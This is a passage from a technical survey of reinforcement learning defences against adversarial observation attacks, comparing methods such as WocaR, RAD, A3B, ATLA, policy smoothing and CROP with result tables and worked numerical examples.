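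In the earlier formula for lost return, the weighted penalty lowers the probability that an attack changes the action, especially in states where the change would lose a lot of value. The worst-attack term lowers the value lost when the action does change, by leading the agent through states where mistakes do less harm. The critic lowers neither by itself, but it supplies the values that the worst-attack term needs.

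The penalty, rather than the worst-attack term, directly makes the policy less sensitive to false observations by pushing the network to shrink the set of actions an attacker can force. The worst-attack term treats the critic's output as fixed, so its gradient does not pass through the certified bounds.

### Results on Atari and simulated robots

Liang and colleagues compared WocaR-DQN with SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN under PA-AD. The table lists WocaR-DQN's score first, then the better of the other two scores.

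| Game | WocaR, no attack | PA-AD at 1/255 | PA-AD at 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 / 20.4 | 19.7 / 18.7 |
| Freeway | 31.2 | 24.9 / 20.1 | 12.3 / 10.8 |
| BankHeist | 1,220 | 1,096 / 1,054 | 754 / 508 |
| RoadRunner | 44,156 | 38,954 / 38,432 | 8,239 / 5,516 |

WocaR had the highest score in every case, but at 1/255 its lead was substantial only on Freeway. At 3/255 it still lost 61 per cent of its score on Freeway and 81 per cent on RoadRunner.

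The advantage was larger on robots. The comparison here includes PA-ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and training a PA-AD attacker against it. For each policy and each kind of learned attack, Liang and colleagues trained 100 attackers and kept the most damaging one. The table gives the return without an attack and the lowest return under any attack tested.

| Robot | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | PA-ATLA | WocaR-PPO |
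|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 6,032 / 4,269 |
| Hopper | 3,705 / 856 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 3,616 / 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 / 1,042 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 4,156 / 2,722 |
| Ant | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,076 / 1,544 | 5,469 / 2,986 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

WocaR had the highest return under attack on all four robots, although it led PA-ATLA on Ant by only 178 points, about the size of the variation between episodes. Nearly any perturbation changes a robot's action a little, so WocaR's lead over SA-PPO suggests that it limits how much those changes reduce the return.

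The gait of WocaR's Walker2d agent fits this explanation, because the agent lowers its body as it moves, which should make a wrong movement less likely to end in a fall. PA-ATLA's agent learned to hop on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overfitting to one attacker. The lower stance may have slowed WocaR's agent, since it earned 4,156 points without an attack, compared with 4,472 for ordinary PPO.

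WocaR also needed less training than PA-ATLA. On Hopper, it took 2 million steps and 2.3 hours, compared with PA-ATLA's 5 million steps and 5.2 hours. On Ant, it took 8.7 hours, compared with 12.3. The search for the worst action took 18 per cent of the training time. On Atari games, WocaR-DQN took about 18 hours, close to RADIAL-DQN's 17 and about half of SA-DQN's 35.

Liang and colleagues also report that WocaR-PPO trained faster on Hopper than SA-PPO, and that SA-PPO took 3.0 hours for the same number of steps. This is surprising, because WocaR includes the SA penalty and trains an extra network. Andam and colleagues found the opposite in their own implementation, where WocaR with the SA penalty took 2.76 hours and SA alone took 2.19 hours.

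### Which part does the work?

Liang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. Without the state weight, WocaR-PPO was less robust on all four robots. On HalfCheetah, the weight helped most against SA-RL and PA-AD. Adding the weight to SA-PPO also made it more robust, so the weight is useful even without a worst-attack term in the policy's objective.

Removing the whole smoothness penalty also made WocaR less robust, but it still did better than PA-ATLA with its own penalty removed. Liang and colleagues concluded that the worst-attack term was decisive.

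The much larger test by Andam and colleagues suggests the opposite, because the worst-attack term failed on HalfCheetah until they added the ordinary SA penalty. Among other differences between the studies, only Liang and colleagues used a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier observations, and Andam and colleagues trained far more attackers against each policy.

In their work on adversarial importance sampling, Andam and colleagues found that the settings that produce the strongest attacker against one policy are often ineffective against another. Testing a policy against only a few attackers can therefore make it look more robust than it is.

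WocaR's training method suggests why the worst-attack term can fail on its own. If the network reacts erratically everywhere, an attacker can force almost any action in almost any state. The worst-attack values are then low for all actions, so they provide little basis for choosing between them. With the penalty, the attacker can force fewer actions, and the critic's values can differ between a route where the remaining mistakes are harmless and one where they are fatal.

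### The price of planning for the worst

Belaire and colleagues object that methods which maximise the worst-case value are too conservative and perform poorly without an attack. In their tests without an attack, WocaR's return was 24 per cent lower than ordinary PPO's on Hopper, 10 per cent lower on HalfCheetah, 8 per cent lower on Walker2d and 4 per cent lower on Ant. Liang and colleagues had found a smaller drop on three of the four robots, and on Hopper their WocaR agent did better than ordinary PPO.

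How much return the agent loses when it isn't under attack depends partly on κ. Liang and colleagues trained agents with 40 values of κ between 0 and 1, and found that higher values raised the return under attack and lowered it otherwise. Loose bounds also make the agent cautious, because they include actions that no attacker could force, and the agent avoids places where only those actions would be dangerous.

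On robots, this caution bought some protection. Under PA-AD in Belaire and colleagues' tests, WocaR lost fewer points than RADIAL on all four:

| Robot | WocaR, no attack / PA-AD | Points lost by WocaR | Points lost by RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,220 / 4,148 | 1,072 | 1,283 |
| Walker2d | 4,594 / 3,895 | 699 | 1,548 |
| Hopper | 3,136 / 2,387 | 749 | 1,449 |
| Ant | 5,421 / 2,779 | 2,642 | 3,274 |

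Planning for the worst case was much less effective on the simulated motorway. WocaR scored 21.5 without an attack, compared with PPO's 24.8. Under each of two short-sighted attacks it scored only about 6, while PPO scored about 14 and 15. On the merging road, WocaR matched PPO without an attack and scored about 12 under each attack, compared with PPO's 10. Worst-case planning therefore doesn't reliably limit the damage, even when the agent gives up some return for it.

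The method has also been difficult to transfer to other algorithms. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) adapts it to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions that reuses old experience, and calls the direct transfer challenging. WocaR already raises both ε and the worst-case weight gradually, which the paper says is to avoid poor exploration and excessive pessimism early in training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) includes a SAC version of the method with a fixed worst-case weight of 0.4 and bounds tighter than IBP's.

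### Estimating the damage without a critic

Certified bounds can also be used to estimate the return under attack without an extra network. Andam and colleagues do this in Advis (adversarial importance sampling), which reweights episodes the agent has already played. For each action in an episode, Advis takes the worst certified probability, as RADIAL-PPO does, and divides it by the probability the action had when the agent chose it. The product of these ratios is the episode's weight, and the weighted average of the returns estimates the return under attack. Training can then raise this estimate or penalise the gap between it and the ordinary return.

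Multiplying the ratios lets the estimate reflect attacks over many steps, but also makes it unstable. In the earlier RADIAL example, an attack reduced the probability density of a good action to 73 per cent of its normal value. Ten such actions in a row reduce the weight to about 4 per cent, so a few episodes can dominate the average. Advis therefore uses short stretches of each episode, limits extreme weights and raises ε gradually.

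The estimate is also not a guaranteed lower bound on the worst-case return. The worst probabilities of different actions may come from different false observations, so the weights may not match any possible attack. The weights also depend on the ordinary advantage, which does not account for later attacks, so they may not reflect the danger of an action that is harmful only if the attacks continue. In Andam and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, Advis still had better worst-case performance than the existing methods.

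## What do regret and beliefs about the true state add?

WocaR uses certified bounds to find the mistakes an attacker could force, and trains the agent to avoid situations where those mistakes would greatly reduce its reward. Belaire and colleagues pursue the same goal without certified bounds. Their first defence, RAD (regret-based adversarial defence), penalises an action if it would earn much less in a nearby true state than in the observed one. Their second, based on adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE), also estimates which nearby state an attacker is most likely to be hiding.

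### Minimax regret

RAD starts from regret, the return a policy would have without an attack minus its return under one. A *minimax regret* policy minimises its largest regret over all possible attackers. This aim can favour a different policy than maximising the worst-case return would. Suppose policy X earns 100 without an attack and 60 under the worst one, while policy Y earns 55 and 50. X has the higher worst-case return, but Y has the smaller regret, 5 against 40, even though it earns less than X in both situations. This is because this definition compares a policy's return under attack only with its own return without one. A policy that ignores its observations has no regret, so minimising regret makes sense only alongside the aim of earning reward.

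Belaire and colleagues give three reasons why minimax regret is hard to optimise. First, there may be infinitely many attackers to consider, and protection against a few may not carry over to the rest. Second, Q-learning builds a policy backwards from good decisions at later steps, but the decisions that minimise regret from the next step on may not be part of the policy that minimises it from the current step. Third, policy gradients would require simulating a huge number of combinations of perturbed observations.

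### CCER, a substitute that adds up step by step

RAD therefore minimises a simpler quantity, cumulative contradictory expected regret (CCER). If the agent observes z and takes action a,

CCER(z) = R(z, a) − (min over s in N(z) of R(s, a)) + γ × average over z′ of CCER(z′),

where N(z) is the set of states within ε of z, and z′ is the next state. Each step adds the gap between the reward the action earns if the observation is correct and the lowest reward it could earn in a neighbouring state. CCER has the property that regret lacks, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can minimise it.

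Suppose that a car observes a gap of 20 metres to the vehicle ahead, and the true gap may be 19 or 21.

| Action | Reward at 20 m | Reward at 19 m | Reward at 21 m | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Brake | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

If the CCER of the next state is 2 after either action and γ is 0.9, keeping speed has a CCER of 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6 and braking has 1.9. An agent that minimises CCER brakes, which gives up 0.4 points of reward if the observation is correct but limits the immediate loss if it is wrong.

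Unlike the SA and RADIAL penalties, CCER can also change the agent's route. In the earlier example of two routes home, the agent loses 100 for a wrong action on the narrow route and 1 on the wide one. If a neighbouring state makes the chosen action wrong at each of the 20 steps, CCER is 2,000 for the narrow route and 20 for the wide one. This ranks the routes correctly but overstates the possible loss on the narrow route, where the first explosion ends the episode and the agent can lose only 100.

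CCER misses harm that comes later. Suppose keeping speed at a distance of 19 metres earns 1 point, just as it does at 20, but makes a crash unavoidable a few steps on. The gap is zero, and the later terms don't include the crash either, because the formula continues from the state that would follow if the observation were correct. WocaR's critic, by contrast, passes later losses back to the action that led to them.

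The minimum is also hard to find. RAD draws ten random states within a radius of 3/255 and uses the lowest reward among them. Belaire and colleagues tried sample sizes of 2, 5, 10 and 20 and found ten sufficient. But the effects of random changes to an image's many pixels mostly cancel out, so ten random states could easily miss a harmful one.

### Three ways to train with CCER

RAD-DRN (deep regret network) works like a DQN, except that it learns each action's CCER and selects the action with the lowest. Because this can make the agent too cautious, the method also trains an ordinary DQN, and then a third network that chooses between the actions the first two select. The third network learns to maximise V − β·CCER, where β sets the degree of caution, and needs only 500 further episodes.

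In each state, RAD-PPO raises the probability of actions whose CCER is below the policy's average. A separate network estimates the lowest reward among the neighbouring states. Neither RAD-DRN nor RAD-PPO is trained against an attacker.

RAD-CHT borrows from cognitive hierarchy theory, a model in behavioural economics in which each player assumes the others reason less deeply. At level 0, the agent and the attacker both act at random. At each higher level, the attacker learns to reduce the returns of lower-level agents, and the agent learns to minimise its CCER against lower-level attackers. A Poisson distribution sets the proportions of the lower levels, so a level-3 agent prepares for a mix of 20 per cent level-0, 40 per cent level-1 and 40 per cent level-2 attackers.

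### How RAD compares with the certified penalties

On the Highway simulations, the RAD policies had these scores without an attack and under the one that the paper describes as a learned attack:

| Road | RAD-DRN | RAD-PPO | RAD-CHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight motorway | 24.9 / 22.7 | 21.0 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 21.1 |
| Merge | 14.9 / 13.2 | 13.9 / 13.9 | 14.7 / 14.7 |
| Roundabout | 10.4 / 9.3 | 9.2 / 9.0 | 9.8 / 9.1 |
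| Intersection | 10.0 / 10.0 | 9.9 / 9.7 | 4.5 / 4.5 |

These losses are small, especially on the straight motorway, where RADIAL fell to 2.4. But on the roundabout CARRL did better than all three, scoring 9.75 points with or without an attack. At the intersection, RAD-CHT lost almost nothing to the attack but scored less than half as much as an unattacked DQN, much like policy Y above.

On Atari games, the attacker interfered only every fifth step. The table gives scores first under the learned attack, which shifts the image, and then under PGD at 5/255.

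| Game | RADIAL | WocaR | RAD-DRN | RAD-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 11.0 / 21.0 | 18.7 / 20.0 | 14.0 / 14.0 | 20.1 / 20.8 |
| Freeway | 29.0 / 24.0 | 19.8 / 28.1 | 30.0 / 27.7 | 30.0 / 29.0 |
| BankHeist | 997 / 1,130 | 1,207 / 1,154 | 1,170 / 1,211 | 1,301 / 1,335 |
| RoadRunner | 23,119 / 24,300 | 25,570 / 12,750 | 29,090 / 27,150 | 33,960 / 33,990 |

Under PGD, RADIAL kept a perfect 21 on Pong while RAD-DRN scored 14. Belaire and colleagues explain that RAD-DRN does poorly when rewards are rare or mostly equal. In Pong nearly every step earns 0, so nearly every gap is 0 too. RAD-PPO uses the same substitute but did not have this problem, which they attribute to PPO being a better algorithm. The choice of algorithm may also account for part of RAD-PPO's lead elsewhere, since on RoadRunner an undefended PPO policy scored 18,309 under the learned attack and an undefended DQN only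 1,193. Comparing RAD-DRN with RADIAL is fairer because both are DQNs, and RAD-DRN is ahead everywhere except on Pong under PGD.

Belaire and colleagues spaced out the attacks to make critical failures rarer, because they considered such failures unhelpful for comparing methods. But a defence against severe damage should be judged partly on critical failures, and these tests may understate them.

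On the simulated robots, RAD and RADIAL are closer. On Walker2d under MAD, RAD-PPO scored 3,922 and RADIAL 3,895, a difference far smaller than the variation between episodes. On Hopper under PGD, RAD-PPO scored 3,110 and RADIAL 3,070. Without an attack, RADIAL scored about 260 to 510 points more on all three robots tested. RADIAL's MAD scores on Walker2d and HalfCheetah are within a point of those Oikarinen and colleagues published, so they were probably reprinted, and the two methods may not have faced exactly the same attack.

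### Treating the true state as hidden

RAD's minimum treats the worst neighbouring state as the true one. An agent could instead estimate how likely each neighbouring state is to be the true one. Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved that, against an attacker with a fixed rule, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, where the best policy generally depends on earlier observations as well as the current one. In their grid with traps, a specialised solver found a policy with eight memory states that almost eliminated the effect of the attack. However, the solver had to be given the attacker's rule, and such solvers can handle only small tasks.

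An agent that cannot see the true state can keep a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Suppose the car's belief assigns equal probability to gaps of 19 and 21 metres. The attacker reports 20 metres 80 per cent of the time when the gap is 19, but only 20 per cent of the time when it is 21. The car should therefore raise the probability of 19 metres from 50 to 80 per cent when it observes 20. For a moving car, an exact belief must also account for how the previous state and action lead to the current state.

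The later paper by Belaire and colleagues defines ACoE as V(z) − U(b). Here V(z) is the return the policy would expect if the observation z were true and nobody attacked, and U(b) is the return it expects under attack, given its belief b. Training minimises a cumulative substitute called C-ACoE:

δ(z, b) = R(z, a) − R(b, a) + γ × average of δ(z′, b′),

where R(b, a) is the reward averaged over the states in the belief. The formula has the same form as CCER, with an average in place of the minimum, and it too adds up differences in immediate reward.

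Belaire and colleagues prove that

|V(z) − U(b) − δ(z, b)| ≤ γKΞ/(1 − γ).

K is the highest value of any state. Ξ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the distribution of next states that would follow if the observation were true and the distribution of next observations under attack.

The theorem guarantees little at the usual settings. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, K can reach 100, which makes the right-hand side 9,900 × Ξ. ACoE cannot exceed 100, so the theorem is informative only if Ξ is below about 1 per cent. In a deterministic environment, an attack that changes the next observation even slightly can make Ξ equal to 1, because total variation distance does not depend on how far apart two states are.

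A second version of the theorem uses Wasserstein distance, which does take this into account. Its limit is γL(ξ + ε)/(1 − γ), where L is the fastest rate at which the value changes with the state, and ξ limits how far apart the next states can be when the current ones are within ε. If L is 1 and both ξ and ε are 0.01, the limit is about 2. But next to a bomb, a small change in position can change the value by 100, so L is very large and the guarantee is weakest where a mistake does the most harm. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can exploit systems that aren't smooth in this way.

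### The A2B and A3B beliefs

An exact belief about the true state requires knowledge of the environment and the attacker that the agent doesn't have. Belaire and colleagues propose two approximations that use only the current observation and the agent's own policy. Both assume that an attacker wants to change the agent's action probabilities as much as possible.

Adversary-aware belief estimation (A2B) assigns a higher probability to a candidate state s the more the policy's action probabilities at s differ from those at the observation z. The probability of s is proportional to exp(KL(π(s) ‖ π(z))), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

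Adversary-attack-aware belief estimation (A3B) also considers what else the attacker could have done. For each candidate, a 50-step PGD attack finds the false observation ν(s) that an attacker would choose there. The candidate's score is

KL(π(z) ‖ π(s)) / KL(π(ν(s)) ‖ π(s)),

and its probability is proportional to the exponential of the score. If a much more disruptive observation was available from s, the attacker probably would not have shown z, and the score is low. In the car example, with invented divergences that are the same in both directions:

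| | 19 m | 21 m |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence between the policy here and at 20 m | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Divergence under the strongest attack from here | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A2B belief | 50% | 50% |
| A3B score | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A3B belief | 65% | 35% |

Keeping speed earns a reward of 0.2 at 19 metres and 1 at 21 metres. The expected shortfall from the observed reward of 1 is therefore 0.4 with A2B and 0.52 with A3B, while CCER uses the worst-case shortfall of 0.8. An agent that uses the A2B or A3B beliefs is less cautious than one that assumes the worst neighbour.

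A3B distinguishes only weakly between candidate states. If PGD finds the strongest attack, every score lies between 0 and 1, so the most likely candidate has at most 2.7 times the probability of the least likely. Both methods also give the observed state the lowest possible weight, because the difference in policy there is zero. In effect, they assume that an attack is under way, although the observed state is the true one whenever there is no attack.

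Another weakness is the assumption about the attacker's aim. An attacker that plans ahead may prefer a small change of action that leads to a trap over a large one that does little harm. Belaire and colleagues accept that their method's beliefs about the true state depend on divergence being a good measure of an attack's strength, but they found that divergence worked better than alternatives such as distance between states or lowest reward.

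Neither belief uses earlier observations, which could rule out states the car could not have reached. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* instead defines the belief as the set of states consistent with the history. Belaire and colleagues tried a version of A3B with two observations and a recurrent network, but on HalfCheetah it raised the score under MAD only from 4,986 to 5,002, while the number of combinations to consider grew sharply.

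During training, the PPO version subtracts λ times C-ACoE from the advantage, with λ = 0.2. A larger λ does not always make the policy safer, since raising it to 0.5 on HalfCheetah lowered the return from 5,538 to 4,286 without an attack and from 4,986 to 4,021 under MAD.

### Results for A2B and A3B

The most useful comparison is under PA-AD, the attack that plans over a whole episode. The table gives returns without and with it.

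| Robot | RADIAL | RAD-PPO | A2B | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,724 / 3,441 | 4,426 / 4,233 | 5,192 / 4,393 | 5,538 / 4,478 |
| Walker2d | 5,251 / 3,703 | 4,743 / 3,864 | 4,760 / 3,997 | 5,341 / 4,931 |
| Hopper | 3,737 / 2,288 | 3,473 / 2,403 | 3,710 / 2,441 | 3,766 / 2,580 |
| Ant | 5,841 / 2,567 | 4,780 / 2,756 | 5,511 / 2,821 | 5,580 / 3,205 |

A3B had the highest return under attack on all four robots and gave up little or no nominal return. Its advantage was large on Walker2d and modest on Hopper. RAD-PPO kept 792 points more than RADIAL on HalfCheetah but less than 200 more on the other robots. Its scores were within 90 points of WocaR's on all four. A2B, A3B and RADIAL all scored 21 on Pong under PGD attacks.

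The Highway results are less reliable. On the straight motorway, A3B scored 23.2 under MAD and 22.6 under PGD, while RAD scored 20.6 and 20.0. But for the older methods, the second paper repeats the first paper's scores under the conflicting attack labels discussed earlier, and it gives the PGD radius as 0.1 instead of 3/255. Without an attack, an ordinary PPO policy scores 22.8 in the first paper and both 24.8 and 28.8 in the second, always with a standard deviation of 5.42.

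If the researchers tested A2B and A3B under the attacks named in the second paper and copied the other scores from the first, the table compares policies that faced different attacks. A3B's lead on the motorway may still be real, but these figures can't establish it. The PA-AD scores for RADIAL, RAD, A2B and A3B don't have this problem, since they are new in the second paper.

### Training against a learned attacker

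Another way to reduce damage is to attack the agent during training. In alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), Zhang and colleagues train an SA-RL attacker against the current agent, then train the agent against that attacker, and repeat. They also give some agents memory with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The table shows returns without an attack and the lowest return across six kinds of attack.

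| Robot | SA-PPO | ATLA | ATLA with LSTM | ATLA with LSTM and SA penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 / 1,076 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |
| Ant | 4,292 / 2,511 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Without memory, ATLA did worse under attack than the SA penalty on every robot. ATLA combined with memory and the penalty did best on all four, so the penalty still helps when the agent also trains against an attacker that plans ahead. The researchers estimated the penalty for these agents by search, because convex relaxation takes a lot of computation for an LSTM.

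A stronger attacker can still defeat an agent trained this way. Sun and colleagues used PA-AD to cut the best ATLA agent's return on Ant to 220. PA-ATLA, which trains against PA-AD instead, kept a return of 2,986 under the same attack. But PA-ATLA did not do better against every attack. On Hopper, SA-RL reduced the PA-ATLA agent's return to 1,529, compared with 1,772 for the ATLA agent.

Belaire and colleagues argue that such agents learn to resist only the attackers they train against. As evidence, they report that random noise with ε = 0.15 cut PA-ATLA's return on HalfCheetah from 6,289 to 3,414. Sun and colleagues had measured 6,215 under random noise of the same size, so this evidence needs checking. Alternating methods have clearer drawbacks. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* notes that they have needed twice as many training steps and have worked only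 with algorithms that learn from fresh experience.

Attacks during training can also be too strong to learn from. In the earlier narrow-bridge example, an agent that always falls off never learns to cross. Schott and colleagues therefore use reward-preserving attacks, which must let an agent that has adapted to them recover at least a fraction α of the gap between the return under the worst attack and the return without an attack. If a state is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, an attack with α = 0.6 must leave at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. A critic estimates the return for different attack strengths, so that training can use weak attacks on the bridge and strong ones on open ground.

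In the experiments, agents trained with a fixed attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. Agents trained with α = 0.6 did better across the whole range of strengths and kept more nominal return than those trained with random strengths. The evidence is thin because it comes from one robot, HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting, and the main tests use a one-step gradient attack that does not plan ahead.

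### Adapting after the attack has begun

*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that changes its policy during use. The method, PROTECTED, trains a small set of policies, aiming for each new one to do better against some attacker than any mixture of the others. The agent picks one policy at the start of each episode and increasingly favours those that have earned the most reward.

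Regret here has a different meaning, the shortfall in reward relative to the best single policy in the set, chosen with hindsight. With K policies, T episodes, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the expected regret per episode is at most 2H√(K ln K / T). For five policies and 1,000 steps, this bound is about 200 points after 800 episodes. After ten episodes it is about 1,790, which exceeds the 1,000-point maximum for an episode and so guarantees nothing.

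In practice the agent adapts much faster. Belaire and colleagues compared PROTECTED with A3B under PA-AD, and reprinted the fully adapted scores from Liu and colleagues' own tests:

| Robot | A3B | PROTECTED, no adaptation | Ten episodes | Full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,478 | 2,331 | 4,522 | 4,411 |
| Walker2d | 4,931 | 4,480 | 5,520 | 5,803 |
| Hopper | 2,580 | 2,210 | 3,221 | 2,896 |
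| Ant | 3,205 | 3,103 | 4,186 | 4,312 |

Without adaptation, PROTECTED did worse than A3B, but after ten episodes it did better on every robot. Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car cannot adapt after a catastrophe. The objection is much weaker for a system that can safely fail a few times, such as a game-playing agent. PROTECTED takes about twice as long to train as WocaR or PA-ATLA. Liu and colleagues also prove that some tasks with only two states and two actions need at least 2^H policies to come close to the best response to every attacker, although three policies were enough to beat earlier methods on these robots.

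### No proof that an action or a return is safe

None of these methods provides such a proof. RAD samples a few neighbouring states, A3B relies on PGD, and ATLA, PA-ATLA and reward-preserving training rely on the attackers they use, so each can miss the worst case. PROTECTED guarantees performance only relative to the policies in its set. If all of them crash under some attack, the agent can crash in every episode and still have no regret. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) accordingly classifies adversarial training as an empirical defence.

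With discrete actions, one can still test whether a finished policy's actions are certified, however the policy was trained. But policies trained for low regret or with beliefs about the true state may well fail this test, as the PGD-trained Atari policies did, because their training does nothing to keep the bounds tight.

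## Can the total reward of an episode be guaranteed?

Certificates for single actions guarantee an episode's return only if every action has one, because one changed action can lead to states that the certificates do not cover. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues therefore considered a certified reward out of reach for most tasks. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) describe the guarantee on the return in such cases as either vacuous or impractical to compute.

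How impractical it is to check every possible episode depends on the share of actions that lack a certificate. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of SA-DQN, that share was 1.6 per cent in BankHeist and 52.5 per cent in RoadRunner. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, an attacker can force either of two actions at each uncertified step, and the share stays the same whatever the attacker does. BankHeist then has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible episodes, few enough to check one by one, while RoadRunner has 2⁵²⁵, or about 10¹⁵⁸.

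### Adding noise to every observation

Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, bounds the total reward without certifying any single action. In both training and use, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number it observes before each decision. If the noise alone could easily have produced what the agent sees under attack, the attack cannot change the odds of any outcome by much.

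Suppose that the noisy agent reaches some return with probability p when nobody attacks. Under attack, the probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. B is the attacker's budget for the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The attacker may spread this budget evenly or spend it all on one decisive frame. With p = 0.9, the guaranteed probability is 0.61 for a budget equal to σ and 0.24 for a budget twice as large.

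The same formula gives a guarantee on the average return. In cartpole, for example, the agent earns one point for each step it survives, so its average return is the sum, over all steps, of the probability of surviving that long. The formula bounds each of these probabilities.

The proof is fairly simple for a single image. Noise turns the true image and the attacked image into two bell curves of the same shape, so only the distance between their centres matters. In an episode, however, the agent's actions reveal something about the noise added to its observations. If a Pong agent makes an odd move, the attacker can infer that the noise has already pushed it towards a mistake, and can choose the next perturbation accordingly. Later perturbations then depend on earlier noise, so the attacked observations no longer follow a bell curve.

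Kumar and colleagues proved that this doesn't weaken the guarantee. They showed first that an attacker gains nothing by choosing at random, and then that the worst case is no worse than that of an attacker who spends the whole budget on the first number of the first observation. The comparison is then again between two bell curves of the same shape, whatever the environment or the policy.

### How much the noise can guarantee

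Kumar and colleagues estimated the unattacked probabilities from 10,000 noisy episodes and stated their guarantees with 95 per cent confidence. One test used a version of Pong that ends after the first point, usually within about 100 steps, with a return of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Even if an agent won all 10,000 rounds, the lower bound on its unattacked win probability would be only about 0.9997. The formula would then guarantee a win probability of 0.92 at a budget of 2σ, 0.67 at 3σ and 0.28 at 4σ.

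In one-round Pong and cartpole, the guaranteed average return of the noisy agents was higher than the average return of undefended agents under attack. The attacker saved its budget for steps where a wrong action would greatly reduce the Q-value. The noisy agents also scored much higher under attack than their guarantees, though Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attack was weak.

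These guarantees are hard to compare with the earlier results for ε = 1/255. An attacker who changes all 84 × 84 pixels by 1/255 in each of 100 frames uses a budget of about 3.3. Keeping that below 3σ would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.1, which is more than the whole range from black to white. Policy smoothing is better suited to attackers who make a few larger changes, including ones that exceed ε.

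The method also failed on the full game of Pong. Its formula must hold even for games in which one early change affects all later rewards, but one rally in Pong has little effect on the next. To do the same harm in every rally, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rallies, while the noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) aimed for tighter bounds in *ReCePS*. They calculate a limit on how far an attack can shift the probabilities of whole episodes, then find the lowest average return possible within that limit. The search involves only two unknown numbers, however long the episode. They choose these numbers using 1,000 noisy episodes and compute the bound from 10,000 more, with 99 per cent confidence. At larger attack budgets, the bounds were higher than those from policy smoothing, especially on Freeway, but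 the advantage shrank as σ increased.

This gain probably comes from better use of limited data. Kumar and colleagues constructed a one-step game in which an attacker reaches their bound exactly, and the construction works for every level of return at once. With unlimited episodes, no valid method that uses only σ and the observed returns could guarantee more. But with 10,000 episodes, their general method allows for an error of 1.4 percentage points in each probability. For an agent that won every round, this would cut the guarantee at 2σ from 0.92 to 0.58, so better use of the same episodes could raise it.

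Mu and colleagues also certify returns against attackers with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes. Policy smoothing already covers these attackers, because this sum is never smaller than B. In the example with p = 0.9 and a budget of σ, policy smoothing guarantees 0.61, while their new method guarantees 0.52. Their certificate for attacks that replace the agent's actions directly, which they tested on cartpole, is a more substantial extension.

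### Training for a higher guarantee

The noise lowers the agent's return even when nobody attacks. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) notes that the certified return is far below the same agent's return without noise, and quickly drops to zero as the attack budget grows. Earlier methods only added noise during training. CAMP (certified-radius-maximising policy) instead trains a DQN to increase the budget it can provably withstand.

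For a target average return ξ, this budget is at least

σ[Φ⁻¹(P) − Φ⁻¹(ξ/r₁)],

where r₁ is the lowest return in a sample of noisy episodes and P is the proved probability of earning at least r₁. If r₁ is 100 and P is 0.98, the average return stays above 50 for any budget up to 2.05σ.

Training cannot increase this quantity directly, because estimating P requires playing many whole episodes and the estimate has no usable gradient. Wang and colleagues reason that the certified return falls because errors at single steps accumulate, so CAMP uses a substitute loss based on the certified radius at each step. One network learns Q-values in the usual way, and a second learns to imitate its actions while the new loss increases the second network's radius. Fischer and colleagues had similarly separated the two tasks with their student network.

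CAMP, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN all train on single steps, but for different guarantees. SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN use penalties that limit how much an attacker can change the network's output by perturbing its input within ε, and their certificates cover single actions. CAMP derives its loss from a guarantee on the total reward of a noisy agent when the attacker has a fixed budget for the whole episode. At best, CAMP's certified return was twice that of the baselines.

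### Following every action an attacker could cause

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) searches through the possible episodes instead. Its agent averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. Averaging limits how fast these values can change with the observation, so each action has a radius below which no attack can make the agent choose it. If the Q-values lie between 0 and 1, the best two averages are 0.8 and 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the attacker must change the observation by at least 0.042 to make the agent take the second action. This limit applies to each observation separately, not to the whole episode, and the change is measured as the square root of the summed squared changes.

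The search builds a tree:

1. With a limit of zero, there is only one possible episode, and its return is the first bound.
2. The program raises the limit to the next value at which another action becomes possible somewhere in the tree.
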